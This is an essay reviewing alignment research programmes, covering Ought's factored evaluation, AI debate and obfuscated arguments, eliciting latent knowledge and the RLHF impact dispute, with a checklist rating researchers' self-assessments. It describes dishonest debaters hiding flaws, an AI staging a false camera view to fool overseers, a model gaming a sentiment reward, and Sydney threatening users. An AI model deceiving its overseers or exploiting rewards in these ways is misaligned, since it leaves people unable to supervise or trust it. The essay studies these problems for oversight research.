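The mistakes are more informative than the scores. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. In the supporting quotations, the reviewer called them "kids" and "brats", meaning immature people in their twenties. The evidence for this meaning was scattered through the review, and no 200-character quotation could convey it. This is a general difficulty for factored cognition, because a judge who sees one piece can't know that something elsewhere changes its meaning. Other mistakes are less informative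 about the method. Under one choice of cut-offs, judges rejected 12 true claims, and in eight of those cases the experts' errors in writing the claims or choosing the evidence were a substantial cause.

Ought planned to try deeper trees and better instructions, and eventually to test claims about whole collections of books. Evans (2020) shared the results on LessWrong in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*. Wei Dai later commented that he found the experiments inconclusive. He asked whether this had been the final update, what had happened, and what that implied for alignment methods of this kind. His was the only comment, and nobody answered it.

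Ought kept working, and Christiano, who was on its board, told Filan that it was trying to turn large language models into useful tools for people. The best known is Elicit, which helps researchers find and summarise papers. In April 2022, Ought's Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun argued for supervising how an AI system reaches its answers as well as the answers themselves. This keeps part of the older idea, because the work must be broken into steps for a supervisor to check them. But their argument doesn't explain why Ought's experiments on arguments ended.

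### A flaw that neither debater can find

Beth Barnes, then at OpenAI, ran debates between people on physics questions. Early on, dishonest debaters could exploit loopholes, such as saying something ambiguous and later claiming whichever meaning was convenient. The researchers fixed this by letting the opponent question a copy of that debater saved at that point, who would not know how the debate had gone since. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described several such fixes and one problem they could not fix, which they called obfuscated arguments.

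They illustrated it with RSA-2048, a number of 617 digits that is known to be the product of two primes, though nobody has published what they are. The question is whether it has any prime factors other than itself. The honest debater says yes and describes a test that detects such numbers without finding their factors, along with a proof that the test works. The dishonest debater says no, picks a suitable number X and argues as follows:

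- RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X.
- RSA-2048 has no prime factor above X.
- Therefore it has none.

At least one of the first two lines is false, but anyone who could reliably tell which one could also factor the number. The honest debater can say only that there must be a mistake somewhere, and the dishonest debater can say the same about the honest proof.

Barnes and Christiano did not think this case would defeat debate, because the honest debater might convince the judge that checking the proof is much easier than finding the factors. They worried more about ordinary arguments with many steps. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a dishonest argument has 1,000 steps, one of them false, and an honest argument has 1,000 true steps. If nobody knows where to look and the judge has time to check 20 steps, he will find the false one 2% of the time. The other 98% of the time, both arguments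 will look equally good to him.

They also described how to build such an argument. The dishonest debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if his answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if his answer is wrong. He argues that the subclaim is true and supports his answer, then defends the subclaim in the same way, and so on. Eventually he is either defending something true or has accumulated several false claims that he can treat as settled, without knowing which claims are false.

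This undermined a theoretical result that had encouraged them. Debate can in principle let a judge with limited time settle every problem in a class called PSPACE, which covers anything a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Barnes and Christiano had extended this to an even larger class. But both results assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power. If the debaters are limited too, the judge can trust debate only on problems in a much smaller class called MA, roughly those whose answers have a written proof short enough to check directly with some random sampling. The debaters might then as well write out their whole proofs for a checker to read. Barnes and Christiano called their earlier hope "overly optimistic".

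This admission of overclaiming is as clear as Redwood's but narrower. They wrote that debate might still help judges with arguments too large for an unaided person, if the arguments were small compared with the computing used in training. Their evidence is that they could build such arguments for every physics question they were studying, though they did not report how often dishonest debaters won with them. Irving and others had pointed out the general problem years earlier, but the finding that people could often build such arguments in ordinary language was new.

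### What made Christiano move on

Six months before the debate report, Christiano (2020) described a different problem in *Inaccessible Information*. A model trained to predict what Alice will say probably has some representation of what she is thinking. People can check the model's predictions of her words, but if they train it to describe her thoughts, which they can't check, it may learn to give whatever answer they will find most believable. He concluded that amplification and debate were unlikely to be enough on their own, because a model would eventually learn things that no amount of breaking questions into smaller ones would produce.

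Quoting only that conclusion could wrongly suggest that Christiano lost faith in June 2020. At the end of the same post, he called iterated amplification "by far our best concrete alignment strategy to scale up". When Dai asked whether he had become more pessimistic, Christiano replied that he hadn't, and that he was trying to pin down the hard cases.

Christiano left OpenAI in early 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. When a forum user asked him about the departure, Christiano (2021) answered in *AMA* that he had wanted to do more theoretical work. He had always expected to return to it, and would probably have left sooner if Irving's departure hadn't left him managing the alignment team. So he did not leave because of the obfuscated arguments of a few months earlier, or at least not mainly. In the same thread he named his best work, including a line of theory that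 ran through amplification "to getting a clear picture of the limits of iterated amplification" and then to his new project. That half-sentence, in a reply to a question about something else, is probably the closest he came to a verdict.

He explained this more fully to Filan that December. Nobody can work out the height of the Eiffel Tower by splitting the question into simpler ones, because someone has to measure it. A neural network learns a huge number of such facts in training. People could in principle split up the learning too, by reading all the training data between them, but amplification requires each piece to be a task the finished model could do, and these pieces would not be. Christiano added that this had always been true, so he had come to take an existing limit more seriously.

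Christiano and Barnes had worked on a partial remedy called imitative generalisation. Developers would search for a reference manual that helps people make good predictions, instead of training a network directly, and people would then use the manual to answer questions they could not answer before. In April 2021 Barnes discussed on AXRP how this could strengthen debate. By December Christiano thought it would not work if the manual had to be text. A network with a billion parameters can contain skills and simulations that would take far more space to write down, and a person given a billion numbers giving the positions of atoms would still not know where the people were.

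The Alignment Research Center therefore concentrated on eliciting latent knowledge, or getting a model to report what it knows. Suppose an AI predicts what a security camera will film and arranges a pretty village in front of the lens while things go badly everywhere else. Its predictions are correct, and a person watching the film would be pleased. Christiano wanted training methods that would make such a model say what was happening outside the camera's view. *Eliciting latent knowledge*, which the centre published soon after the interview, focuses mostly on cases where the model and the person use different concepts to think about the world.

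In the interview Christiano listed amplification and debate among techniques he had worked on in the past, but he had not given up the idea behind amplification. He said he was very interested in other people's research on AI systems that help humans evaluate harder and harder answers, which is very close to what amplification was meant to do.

### Debate after 2021

Other people kept working on debate. In an undated talk, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Sam Bowman described debate between AI systems with a human moderator as the main agenda in his group's attempt to get true answers out of models. He said it grew out of the work by Irving, Christiano, Amodei and Barnes. "Scalable oversight" is now the usual name for research on supervising AI that knows more than its supervisors.

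In *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, Brown-Cohen (2024) explained that an AI may do a calculation quickly in its own way even when a version a person could follow would be impossibly long. Debate should let the AI's short calculation guide a search through the long version, but the natural ways of doing this run into the problem of obfuscated arguments.

In June 2025 a group including researchers at the UK AI Security Institute proposed a way round this called prover-estimator debate. One AI, Alice, splits a claim into subclaims. The other, Bob, gives a probability for each subclaim and doesn't have to find a flaw. Alice picks a subclaim where she thinks his estimate is wrong, and the debate continues from there. If she has hidden a flaw that neither of them can locate, she doesn't know which estimate to attack. The group proved that Bob can produce estimates that leave her guessing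 no better than chance, using not much more computing power than she has, so lying gains her almost nothing.

The group's proof that honest arguments will succeed also assumes that the argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities don't overturn the conclusion. A chain of 100 independent steps, each 99% certain, is not stable, because the chance that all of them hold is only about 37%. An argument that needs any two of three independent pieces of evidence, each 90% reliable, is much safer, because at least two will hold 97% of the time. The group proved that enough independent evidence always makes a stable argument possible, but it is unknown whether most important questions have that much.

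Barnes was impressed by the mathematics but did not think it should change people's minds much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She had framed the problem as telling long honest arguments from dishonest ones, and the new protocol does not help with her original examples if the honest argument is unstable. One reply was that the result should still significantly change most people's views, because they hadn't realised that dishonest arguments could be dealt with separately. Both can be right, since the protocol makes debate safer against dishonest debaters but may still be unable to accept many true answers.

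Barnes also softened part of her earlier case, saying that her recipe for building obfuscated arguments might not work for every false claim and that the honest debaters in her experiments might have done better with several independent lines of evidence. She wanted new experiments with well-trained judges. A member of the group agreed that more were needed and said that later experiments on oversight had been too small to detect the problem. In the same discussion, the group accepted that consistent bias in human judges was a big issue, because Alice can choose subclaims that exploit it.

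### The statements in order

| Date | Speaker | Claim | Reason for stopping? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Christiano, reported by AI Impacts | Amplification looks promising and would be useful even if it isn't the answer | No |
| January 2020 | Ought | Judges who see one step at a time can catch some bad arguments, but the method is brittle | No, it planned larger trees |
| June 2020 | Christiano | Amplification won't be enough alone, but is the best concrete strategy | No |
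| December 2020 | Barnes and Christiano | Debaters can hide flaws that neither side can find | A reason not to rely on long arguments |
| April 2021 | Christiano | He left OpenAI to do theory | For leaving the job, not the approach |
| December 2021 | Christiano, to Filan | Splitting up questions can't recover facts learned in training | Yes, the clearest one |
| Undated | Bowman | Debate is his group's main agenda for truthful answers | No |
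| June 2024 | Brown-Cohen | Natural forms of debate still meet obfuscated arguments | No |
| June 2025 | UK AI Security Institute researchers and colleagues | A new protocol makes hidden flaws unprofitable | No |
| 2025 | Barnes | The new protocol doesn't settle the original problem | No |

The rows are less independent than they look. Christiano speaks in five of them, helped invent debate and sat on Ought's board. William Saunders worked on Ought's experiment and built the interface for Barnes's debates. If several of these people shared a mistaken view of the problem, it could show up in half the table.

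### Four ways a programme can end

People often say that a programme "didn't work out", which can mean at least four things.

These statements don't show that amplification failed, because none of them describes a fair test of it. Ought tested people on short arguments and could not tell whether longer ones helped. A fair test would have needed far more claims and argument trees several layers deep, with the cut-offs fixed in advance.

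"It met an unsolved obstacle" is the best-supported description, though there are two obstacles, and they need different remedies. Obfuscated arguments are a problem when a human-readable argument exists but is too long to search, whereas facts learned in training may have no such argument. The 2025 protocol addresses only the first obstacle, so even a complete success would not resolve Christiano's main reason for moving on.

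The explanation that something else looked better fits Christiano, though he had wanted to return to theory anyway. In 2021 he gave himself roughly even odds of finding an algorithm that looked on paper as though it should work, and thought he might wind down the theory work by the end of 2022 if it went nowhere. He could have made this bet on a new approach while still thinking well of the old one.

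"Part of it was absorbed" is true of debate, which other researchers took up under a new name, and to a lesser degree of Ought's interest in supervising steps. This verdict deserves the most suspicion, because almost any abandoned idea resembles some later one. One check is whether the later work still needs the original assumption. Bowman's version does, since he wants every answer that people rely on to rest on something a person fully understood, whereas Elicit could be useful even if factored cognition were false.

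### Inferences to avoid

The researchers' statements do not support a simple story in which Ought's experiment disappointed, Barnes found the fatal flaw and Christiano gave up, although the dates fit. Christiano still called amplification the best strategy five months after Ought's report. When he explained his change of mind at length, he talked about facts learned in training, not obfuscated arguments. Nobody at Ought said that the experiment led to Elicit. Language models had become much more capable in the meantime, which could explain the move just as well.

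Barnes showed that people could construct obfuscated arguments, but nobody yet knows how often trained models would, so this doesn't establish that such arguments will defeat debates between AI systems. The new protocol doesn't establish that they won't, because its proof concerns idealised players and the group had not yet turned it into a training method.

Ought's silence is the weakest evidence, because organisations drop programmes without a statement for many reasons besides bad results. Dai asked the right question, and a short answer from any of the five people who ran the experiment would be more useful than further guesses based on the dates.

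## Judging a defence: Paul Christiano on training from human feedback

Christiano gave his reasons for leaving amplification only in passing, but he defended some earlier work at length. In January 2023, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, he wrote that he still stood behind the research on human feedback he had done at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. Critics thought this research had brought dangerous AI closer. Whether they were right depends on what would have happened without it.

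### How the training works

The method's full name is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A language model starts by learning to predict text, which makes it knowledgeable but not especially helpful. If you ask it a question, it may respond with more questions. Developers then take three steps:

1. They have the model write several answers to the same prompt, and people choose the better ones.
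2. They train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices by giving each answer a score r.
3. They train the language model to write answers that score highly.

In the second step, the scores usually correspond to probabilities:

chance that a person prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen, and a one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to about 73%. Training adjusts the scores to fit the choices people made. The reward model can then rate far more answers than people could read.

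A language model may also learn to exploit the score. *Compendium of problems with RLHF* retells Christiano's story of an OpenAI model that was rewarded for positive sentiment and trained too hard. The model converged on wedding parties as the most positive subject and wrote about them whatever the prompt. Developers usually penalise a model for drifting too far from the original.

The main alternative to RLHF is supervised fine-tuning, in which people write or choose good answers and the model learns to imitate them. Much of the argument about Christiano's work concerns how much better RLHF is than this.

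### Why he did the work

Since 2015 Christiano had believed that the simplest plausible way to align an AI was for people, perhaps with AI help, to judge its actions by their likely consequences and train it to take the actions they rated highly. He expected simple versions to run into trouble because consequences are hard to judge and an AI might behave well until it was able to do something catastrophic. Amplification and adversarial training were meant to help with these problems. But before 2017 most researchers he talked to thought that training on expensive human judgments was impractical, so they weren't interested in what would go wrong later.

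He therefore wanted to make the basic version work. He had considered using artificial feedback from a program, but his manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him that real human feedback would be more convincing. He hoped to have a language-model version by mid-2018 and a prototype of amplification by the end of that year. By his own account, both timelines were about two and a half times too optimistic.

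Looking back, Christiano thought that researchers can learn more about how RLHF fails by building it than by arguing about it, and that few people will take an exotic failure seriously while ordinary ones remain unfixed. Debate and similar proposals need the same machinery. These reasons hold even if RLHF isn't a solution. He wrote that improving or studying it wasn't automatically alignment research or necessarily good on balance, and that each project needed an argument that it addressed an important failure. His examples were failures too rare to show up in training, questions whose answers people can't judge, and models that know something they aren't telling.

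### The harms he considered

The most serious criticism was that RLHF makes AI more useful and profitable and so hastens dangerous capabilities. Christiano answered that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now", since imitation worked nearly as well, and that other people would have adopted it once it mattered commercially. He also thought avoiding RLHF would create an overhang, meaning unused capability that people don't know about, so progress would be slower at first and then more abrupt when they found out.

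Other critics said that RLHF hides problems instead of fixing them. Christiano replied that researchers can still train models without it, and that companies would otherwise use cruder fixes. Critics also claimed that RLHF is less safe than imitation. He was uncertain, but said this was probably false when comparing two equally useful models.

Christiano conceded the most to people who think the whole approach can't work. He wrote that if they were right, most of the benefits he claimed would not be real. But he thought nobody knew how far models could surpass human ability before the difficulties began, or how likely a model was to become deceptive despite simple precautions.

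### The objection from ChatGPT

The strongest reply came from Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong. He was "very confused" that Christiano could call RLHF unimportant to the bottom line just after ChatGPT's success, because he thought RLHF was nearly the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He guessed that ChatGPT, by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's value, was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, and he credited most of that to RLHF. His estimate covers the whole industry and is separate from the $10 billion that Microsoft had just invested in OpenAI, which The Economist reported in *The race of the AI labs heats up*.

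Habryka also recalled arguing for two years that RLHF was removing an obstacle to selling AI, while its supporters, including Christiano, thought a large effect was unlikely. He said he might be misremembering the details.

Christiano attributed ChatGPT's success mainly to its chat interface, how easy it was to try, and the public not having noticed how good language models had become. He thought a version trained by imitating good conversations would have done about as well. He first called the $10 billion figure unreasonable. After Habryka explained that he was counting all AI spending, some $200 billion to $500 billion a year including money spent inside large companies, Christiano said he could probably accept an increase of 2% to 5%.

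After that they mainly disagreed about how much sooner powerful AI would arrive. Their estimates are easy to mix up because they concern different things:

| Who | What the estimate covers | How much sooner |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano, in a footnote added long after the post | His own work on RLHF and early language models, 2017–2020 | A few days |
| Christiano, in the comments | The release of ChatGPT | 1 to 4 weeks |
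| Habryka | The extra investment ChatGPT attracted | 8 to 16 weeks |

Both men presented these numbers as guesses. Habryka raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by half after hearing that it had reached 100 million monthly users. In his link-blog entry *19th February 2023*, Willison (2023) thought a press report of more than 30 million users was much more reliable, because the 100 million figure came from a company that estimates traffic partly from browser extensions.

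### How much better was it than imitation?

OpenAI had released two similar models, one that learned by imitating highly rated answers and a later one that used RLHF. Christiano had seen comparisons suggesting that the second was only modestly better. The models may have learned from different data, so the difference may not be due to RLHF alone. Another commenter, Gwern, pointed out that a model's average quality on ordinary tasks is a poor guide to how it handles users trying to make it misbehave. A company worried about its reputation may care more about how it handles those users, so RLHF could have improved average quality only slightly and still have determined whether a product was fit to release.

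In *What just happened?*, Ngo sides with Habryka and cites two pieces of evidence. One is OpenAI's report that people preferred the answers of InstructGPT, a model trained with RLHF, to those of a GPT-3 model more than 100 times its size. Ngo adds that the larger model had already had supervised fine-tuning, but that isn't in OpenAI's sentence. If the larger model had not, the comparison shows the value of training a model to follow instructions but can't separate the effect of RLHF from that of imitation, because InstructGPT had learned from both. InstructGPT had also trained on the preferences of OpenAI's labellers, so Beth Barnes thought it was probably overfitted to them.

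The other is Sydney, the chatbot Microsoft launched in its Bing search engine in February 2023, which soon began insulting and threatening users. Ngo writes that Sydney had no RLHF. Habryka made the same argument in 2023, but said it was based on Gwern's guesses about how Microsoft had trained Sydney. A commenter replied that Microsoft had probably trained Sydney badly, because it repeated itself in ways that earlier models without RLHF did not. So Ngo states as fact in 2026 what was a guess in 2023. Even if the guess was right, Sydney is one badly made example of a model trained without RLHF.

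### If others would have built it anyway

A simple calculation shows how much depends on Christiano's claim that others would have built it. The numbers are invented. Suppose RLHF brought useful AI products forward by 12 months compared with a world without it, and there was an 80% chance that somebody else would have supplied it at the same time. Then

expected speed-up = 12 months × (1 − 0.8) = 2.4 months

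| Chance that others would have supplied it at the same time | Expected speed-up |
|---|---|
| 50% | 6 months |
| 80% | 2.4 months |
| 95% | 18 days |
| 99% | About 4 days |

Someone who believes the top row can reasonably call the work a serious mistake, and someone who believes the bottom row can call the harm trivial, even if they agree about everything else, including what RLHF did for ChatGPT. Neither Christiano nor Habryka measured this probability.

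If the others would instead have taken three months longer in that 80% of cases, the expected speed-up doubles to 4.8 months (0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 12). Christiano said that RLHF would have come "sooner or later", and told another commenter that doing things sooner matters a lot.

The evidence is mixed on whether others would have developed RLHF by themselves. Several groups were publishing similar instruction training around the time of InstructGPT. According to the report Willison summarised, OpenAI released ChatGPT mainly to avoid being upstaged. If so, OpenAI expected rival chatbots, but this doesn't show that the rivals would have found RLHF without its work. Christiano thought that John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, would have done RLHF or something equally good. Habryka answered that Schulman cared about safety and might have been talked out of it.

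He wanted to see companies with no ties to Christiano's circle do the same, but those are hard to find among the early adopters. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, and Geoffrey Irving, who had led OpenAI's work on language models and feedback, was in charge of DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow. Ngo quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, as saying that he hadn't expected the method to work, because it seemed too easy. If the "others" are mostly colleagues with the same reasons, the argument against RLHF might have persuaded them.

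The alignment company Conjecture warned in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023) that if every alignment researcher reasoned like this, their small accelerations would add up. Suppose three companies are all about to build the same thing. Each can truthfully say that stopping alone would change almost nothing, even though the three together are responsible for the whole 12 months. So the smallness of one person's effect can excuse that person, but it doesn't show that the community's policy was wise.

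Conjecture also argued, less convincingly, that a small early push has large effects later because progress is exponential. On a steady exponential curve, a one-month head start remains a one-month head start, however large the gap in capability becomes. The head start grows only if the early success attracts money or people, or speeds up research itself, which is closer to what worried Habryka.

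The same probability applies to the benefits, because if someone else would have supplied RLHF at the same time, they would also have supplied the safety research built on it. Christiano's defence is consistent only if safety researchers had RLHF well before it was worth much commercially, and if companies would then have caught up quickly. He did say something like this. But in a reply to Habryka, he said the argument against his work's impact that he found most compelling was that most of the research meant to follow RLHF hadn't worked well on models the size of GPT-3, so researchers could have waited. He had expected debate and breaking questions into parts to start working on models about a hundred times smaller than they turned out to need. This weakens the case for an early start more than anything Habryka wrote about ChatGPT.

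### Its limits and its place in later training

Later in 2023, a long survey of RLHF's flaws classed some as open problems and others as fundamental limitations, and recommended combining RLHF with other safeguards. *Open problems and fundamental limitations of RLHF*, a forum post about the survey, says that the method offers new capabilities but "faces many old problems", which researchers had been demonstrating for years. It also called for companies to disclose more about how they use RLHF, so that outsiders could track whether the problems were getting better. The survey fits Christiano's view that simple versions of RLHF would run into difficulties. It counts against treating a well-behaved chatbot as evidence that alignment is nearly solved, but Christiano had not done that.

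RLHF's basic recipe has lasted, but people now supply less of the feedback. Anthropic replaced some human judgments with an AI's in a method called constitutional AI, then used models to write tests and look for failures. Ngo regards this as the opposite of what RLHF's founders promised. They had justified RLHF as a first step towards principled ways for people to check AI, and he writes that "to a first approximation, this next thing never came". That is too harsh on debate, a method researchers are still developing, but no company has shown that such a method lets people reliably supervise a model that knows more than they do. Ngo suspects that grading tasks nobody can yet check will be the next bottleneck on capabilities. If so, people who work on supervising AI will soon face the same charge as Christiano.

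### Tests for any defence

One test of a defence is whether it states the best case against the work. Christiano listed several charges and said which would be most damaging if true. ChatGPT was already famous when he wrote, but he mentioned it only in a footnote he added later. He made his best argument against the work's impact in the comments.

A useful defence gives a counterfactual that somebody could dispute. "Others would have done it" is too vague. A better version names the others, gives a date and a probability, and applies the same probability to the benefits as to the harms. Christiano named Schulman when pressed and later estimated his own effect in days, which is more than most people offer, but he didn't show how he got from the name to the estimate.

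Christiano treated the likelihood of deceptive AI as an open empirical question, but he didn't say what evidence would make him regret working on RLHF. Habryka came closer when he offered to bet that Sydney would still fail much more badly than ChatGPT if Microsoft tried to repair it with more supervised training and no RLHF. Christiano could have named a similar test, such as whether a company with no former OpenAI staff could build a chatbot as popular as ChatGPT by imitation alone.

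## Rating how candid a self-assessment is

Christiano admitted that his early timelines for human feedback had been too optimistic, but he did not say what would make him regret the work. Someone who asks only whether he was candid has to average the admission and the omission. Eight narrower questions let a reader rate them separately. The questions cover what an author discloses, not whether the author's assessment of the work is right.

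### The eight questions

An author can pass any of these in appearance only, so each comes with something to watch for.

1. Does it restate the original goal? Readers need the goal to measure the shortfall, but authors can change it in the retelling, as Redwood's follow-up did by leaving out an exemption. A goal can also be too broad to miss. No experiment could have shown the DeepMind team that it was failing to make advanced AI go well.

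2. Does it name the test and the baseline? A weak baseline satisfies the wording of the question, as when Redwood's first post compared its attack software with labelling random snippets instead of with people working unaided.

3. Does it give unfavourable numbers? "We were disappointed" could describe a near miss or a rout. Even when a number is there, the words around it can shrink it, as "slightly worse" did in one passage of the DeepMind report.

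4. Does it say what the work cost? The useful answer covers money, people and months, and when the team knew enough to stop. A total for the whole organisation is no substitute. The grant that MIRI acknowledged in its 2020 update paid for everything the institute did, not just the programme that failed.

5. Does it separate a bad idea from bad execution? Blaming execution protects the idea, and any team can do it. Listing every possible explanation without choosing is safer still, as Soares did in 2020. It is better to test one of the explanations, as the DeepMind researchers did when they retrained their autoencoders on chat data.

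6. Does it record dissent among the authors or their colleagues? A remark that views differ costs nothing. Bourgon's footnote gave Lisa Thiergart's name, her reasons and a forecast with dates. People who have already left are easy to overlook here, and Demski's account of working under MIRI's secrecy came out only after he had lost his job.

7. Does it correct the original document? Many people who reach an old post through a search or a citation never see the later one. The psychologist Rohrer (2021) suspects that the static format of journal articles is at odds with self-correction, and that science may need articles that authors can update in versions. Authors of forum posts can already do this. A notice saying "see our update" is only half a correction if it doesn't say which claims no longer hold.

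8. Does it say what would reverse the verdict? "Strong new evidence" is an empty answer. Kantamneni and Engels did better with their proposed benchmark for finding flaws in data, because autoencoders could win it. In December the DeepMind team said only what would not change its mind, namely a later arrival of advanced AI.

### Ten documents scored

In the table below, "part" means that the document answers some of the question. "None" means that no answer was found, so an overlooked footnote could change that score. A question mark means that a reasonable scorer might disagree.

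| Document | Goal | Test | Bad numbers | Cost | Idea or execution | Dissent | Original corrected | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood follow-up, 2022 | part | yes | yes | none | yes | none | yes | part? |
| Kantamneni and Engels, 2025 | part | yes | yes | none | part | none | part | part |
| DeepMind on autoencoders, March 2025 | part | yes | yes | none | yes | part? | none | none |
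| DeepMind's pragmatic turn, December 2025 | yes | part | none | part? | yes | yes | none | part? |
| MIRI, 2020 | yes | none | none | part | part | part? | none | none |
| Bourgon, 2024 | yes | none | none | none | none | yes | none | part? |
| Barnes and Christiano, 2020 | yes | part | none | none | yes | none | part | part? |
| Christiano on human feedback, 2023 | yes | none | part | none | n/a | n/a | n/a | part |
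| Turner on his own work, 2024 | yes | n/a | n/a | none | yes | n/a | yes | none |
| Harms on corrigibility, 2025 | yes | yes? | n/a | none | yes | n/a | none | none |

Most of the question marks reflect where an answer appeared or how complete it was. Nanda mentioned disagreement within his team only in the discussion under the March report. He described the first half of 2024 as unproductive in a talk, but the December post contains admissions of error with no estimate of the time lost. Soares reported that many at MIRI still had hope for the theory but did not name them or give their arguments. The only dated forecast in Bourgon's statement is in Thiergart's dissent. Redwood described a better experiment, and Barnes and Christiano described conditions under which debate might still work, but neither said what result would make them change their minds. Harms has a "yes" for the test because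 one tests a formula with a counterexample, though a scorer who wants an experiment would disagree.

The three experimental reports at the top of the table outscore the three strategy statements below them only because of the columns for tests and numbers, which anyone who runs an experiment can report. Counting two points for a "yes" and one for a "part", the experimental reports score 10, 8 and 8 out of 16, and the strategy statements 9, 5 and 5. Without those two columns, the experimental reports score 6, 4 and 4, and the strategy statements 8, 5 and 5. The strategy statements would still lead by 14 points to 12 if a strict scorer changed every question mark in these six rows to "none". They do better on the original goal and on dissent, perhaps because an organisation that changes direction has to explain itself to staff and donors who remember the old one. Six documents can't establish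 a rule, but they are a reason not to treat a report full of measurements as candid in every respect.

The question about cost gets the fewest answers. Eight of the ten documents don't address it, and the other two answer it only in part. This is odd, because authors know roughly what they spent and could report it without further research. They may leave it out because it would let outsiders work out what each result was worth. But outsiders can still make their own estimates. Redwood's anonymous critics did, and the argument then started from their figure instead of Redwood's.

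No document fully answers the question about reversal either. Only Redwood and Turner went back and marked the original.

### Agendas dropped without a statement

The checklist can only rate published self-assessments, so it doesn't cover proponents who quietly stop working on an agenda, however many of them there are.

The best place to look for such cases is the yearly catalogue of the field, whose 2025 edition came from Arb Research. In the first edition, *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety* (2023), the compilers complained that the field had "nearly no ratchet", meaning no common knowledge of what people had abandoned or renamed, or why. Every year they also include a "Graveyard" of work they believe is inactive.

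The graveyard for 2023, in *Appendices to the live agendas*, has at least 17 entries and gives no reason for any of them. They fall into three groups:

- Ten come with a new name, a pointer to related work or a remark that the idea lives on. Impact measures, for example, are now "power aversion".
- Three carry question marks, because the compilers themselves weren't sure.
- Four stand without comment: a training scheme of Evan Hubinger's called market-making, MIRI's logical inductors, quantilizers (AI systems that choose at random among good options instead of taking the best), and the automatic generation of explanations for what parts of a network do.

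The next year's graveyard, in *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024), has five entries, only one of which is a research project, on interactions between language models. The others are a research institute, a set of former OpenAI teams, MIRI's agent foundations team, whose departure MIRI announced, and David Krueger's laboratory at Cambridge. The same review lists Krueger's laboratory at Mila, a Canadian institute, as active. The 2025 graveyard has two entries, half of Meta's research laboratory FAIR and the "science of evals", and it points to continuing work on the second.

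The three graveyards have at least 24 entries, five of which may be agendas that people dropped without explaining why. None of the five is confirmed, because the lists don't record whether anyone gave reasons, and a proponent may have done so in a talk or a comment. The true number could also be higher. Amplification isn't among the five because its entry points to newer work, yet no proponent seems to have published an account of why they left it. The defensible count is therefore one documented case, amplification together with Ought's experiments, and five candidates that somebody would need to check by asking the proponents.

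The lists are too rough to support more than that. The compilers used only public information and spent about an hour on each entry in 2024 and about two in 2025. They left out exploratory work that had no manifesto, which is probably the easiest kind to abandon quietly. Steven Byrnes's research on social instincts was in the 2023 edition but missing from the 2024 one, although he was still doing it. The compilers restored it after he commented. The first graveyard listed debate as something that now had other names, but *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* includes several new papers on it.

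Researchers may also be silent because they are working in private. The compilers list such cases separately. In 2024 the list included an Anthropic project on supervising a model's written reasoning, and in 2025 it had three organisations that were active but had published no technical safety work.

Some self-assessments are missing because nobody is left to write them. The 2024 graveyard lists OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on aligning AI more capable than people, and the 2025 edition notes that the team has no named successor. The compilers put 14 people under the heading "Old-school OpenAI", including Richard Ngo, John Schulman and William Saunders, who had worked on Ought's experiment. People who leave a company may explain their departure, but no one person is responsible for assessing the research they did together.

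### What happened when psychologists were asked

Psychology has better evidence on how much researchers leave unsaid. Dana Carney's research had claimed that expansive "power poses" affect people. In 2016 she announced that she no longer believed in the effects and revealed new details of how she had done the study. Her statement inspired Rohrer, Tierney and colleagues (2021), in *Putting the Self in Self-Correction*, to invite other psychologists to do the same.

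The invitation was deliberately limited to researchers who had lost confidence in the main result of one of their own empirical studies, mostly because of flaws in its theory, design or analysis, and who took responsibility for the errors. A failed replication by other people was not enough to qualify. The project's website had about 4,700 page views, and public comment was overwhelmingly positive, but only six statements arrived in the first round and seven more after the team reopened the call. Rohrer recalled on Social Science Space that the statements "trickled in very slowly", with repeated requests, over more than a year.

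Seven of the 13 statements admitted to some form of p-hacking, which means trying several analyses and reporting the one that gives the desired result. Christopher Chabris had studied 16 chess masters and concluded that the right half of the brain mattered more for recognising positions. He later wrote that he and his co-author had tried different rules for discarding unusual trials and chosen an uncommon one that suited their hypothesis. Readers of the original article could not have known this. Richard Lucas still found his reason for excluding some participants convincing, but admitted he would never have looked for misunderstandings if the results had come out the way he wanted.

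To find out whether these 13 were unusual, Rohrer and colleagues ran an anonymous survey of 316 scientists from various fields. It found that 44% had lost confidence in at least one of their findings, and another 14% weren't sure whether they had. The loss of confidence was on the public record in only 17% of the cases. About 12% of respondents, or some 38 people, had a case that would have met the project's strict rules, nearly three times the number of statements the project received from the whole discipline.

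The others gave these reasons for keeping quiet, and could choose more than one. The last column is a guess at how each reason applies to alignment.

| Reason | Share | In alignment research |
|---|---|---|
| Not sure enough | 68% | Probably stronger, since an agenda rarely has one decisive test |
| The finding had attracted little attention | 46% | Applies to small agendas |
| Co-authors' feelings | 33% | Probably stronger, since the field is small |
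| No suitable venue | 25% | Weaker, because the Alignment Forum exists |
| Unsure how to communicate it | 25% | Weaker, because there are examples to copy |
| Worry about how others would see it | 24% | Unclear |

If alignment researchers went public at the same rate, there would be about five undisclosed losses of confidence for each one made public. There are good reasons not to rely on that figure. The team recruited through mailing lists and social media, and warned that the respondents were not representative. People who doubted their work may have been keener to take part. The survey also asked about single findings, and it is harder to drop a whole programme unnoticed than one article.

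A public statement of doubt isn't enough if nobody sees it. Researchers who had made their doubts public mostly did so in a later article, at a conference or on social media, with no direct link from the original paper. In January 2018 a German weekly newspaper reported that people with noble-sounding surnames were more often managers, although the researchers had already corrected that finding. The journalist published a correction within a month of learning about theirs.

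### Pressures in both directions

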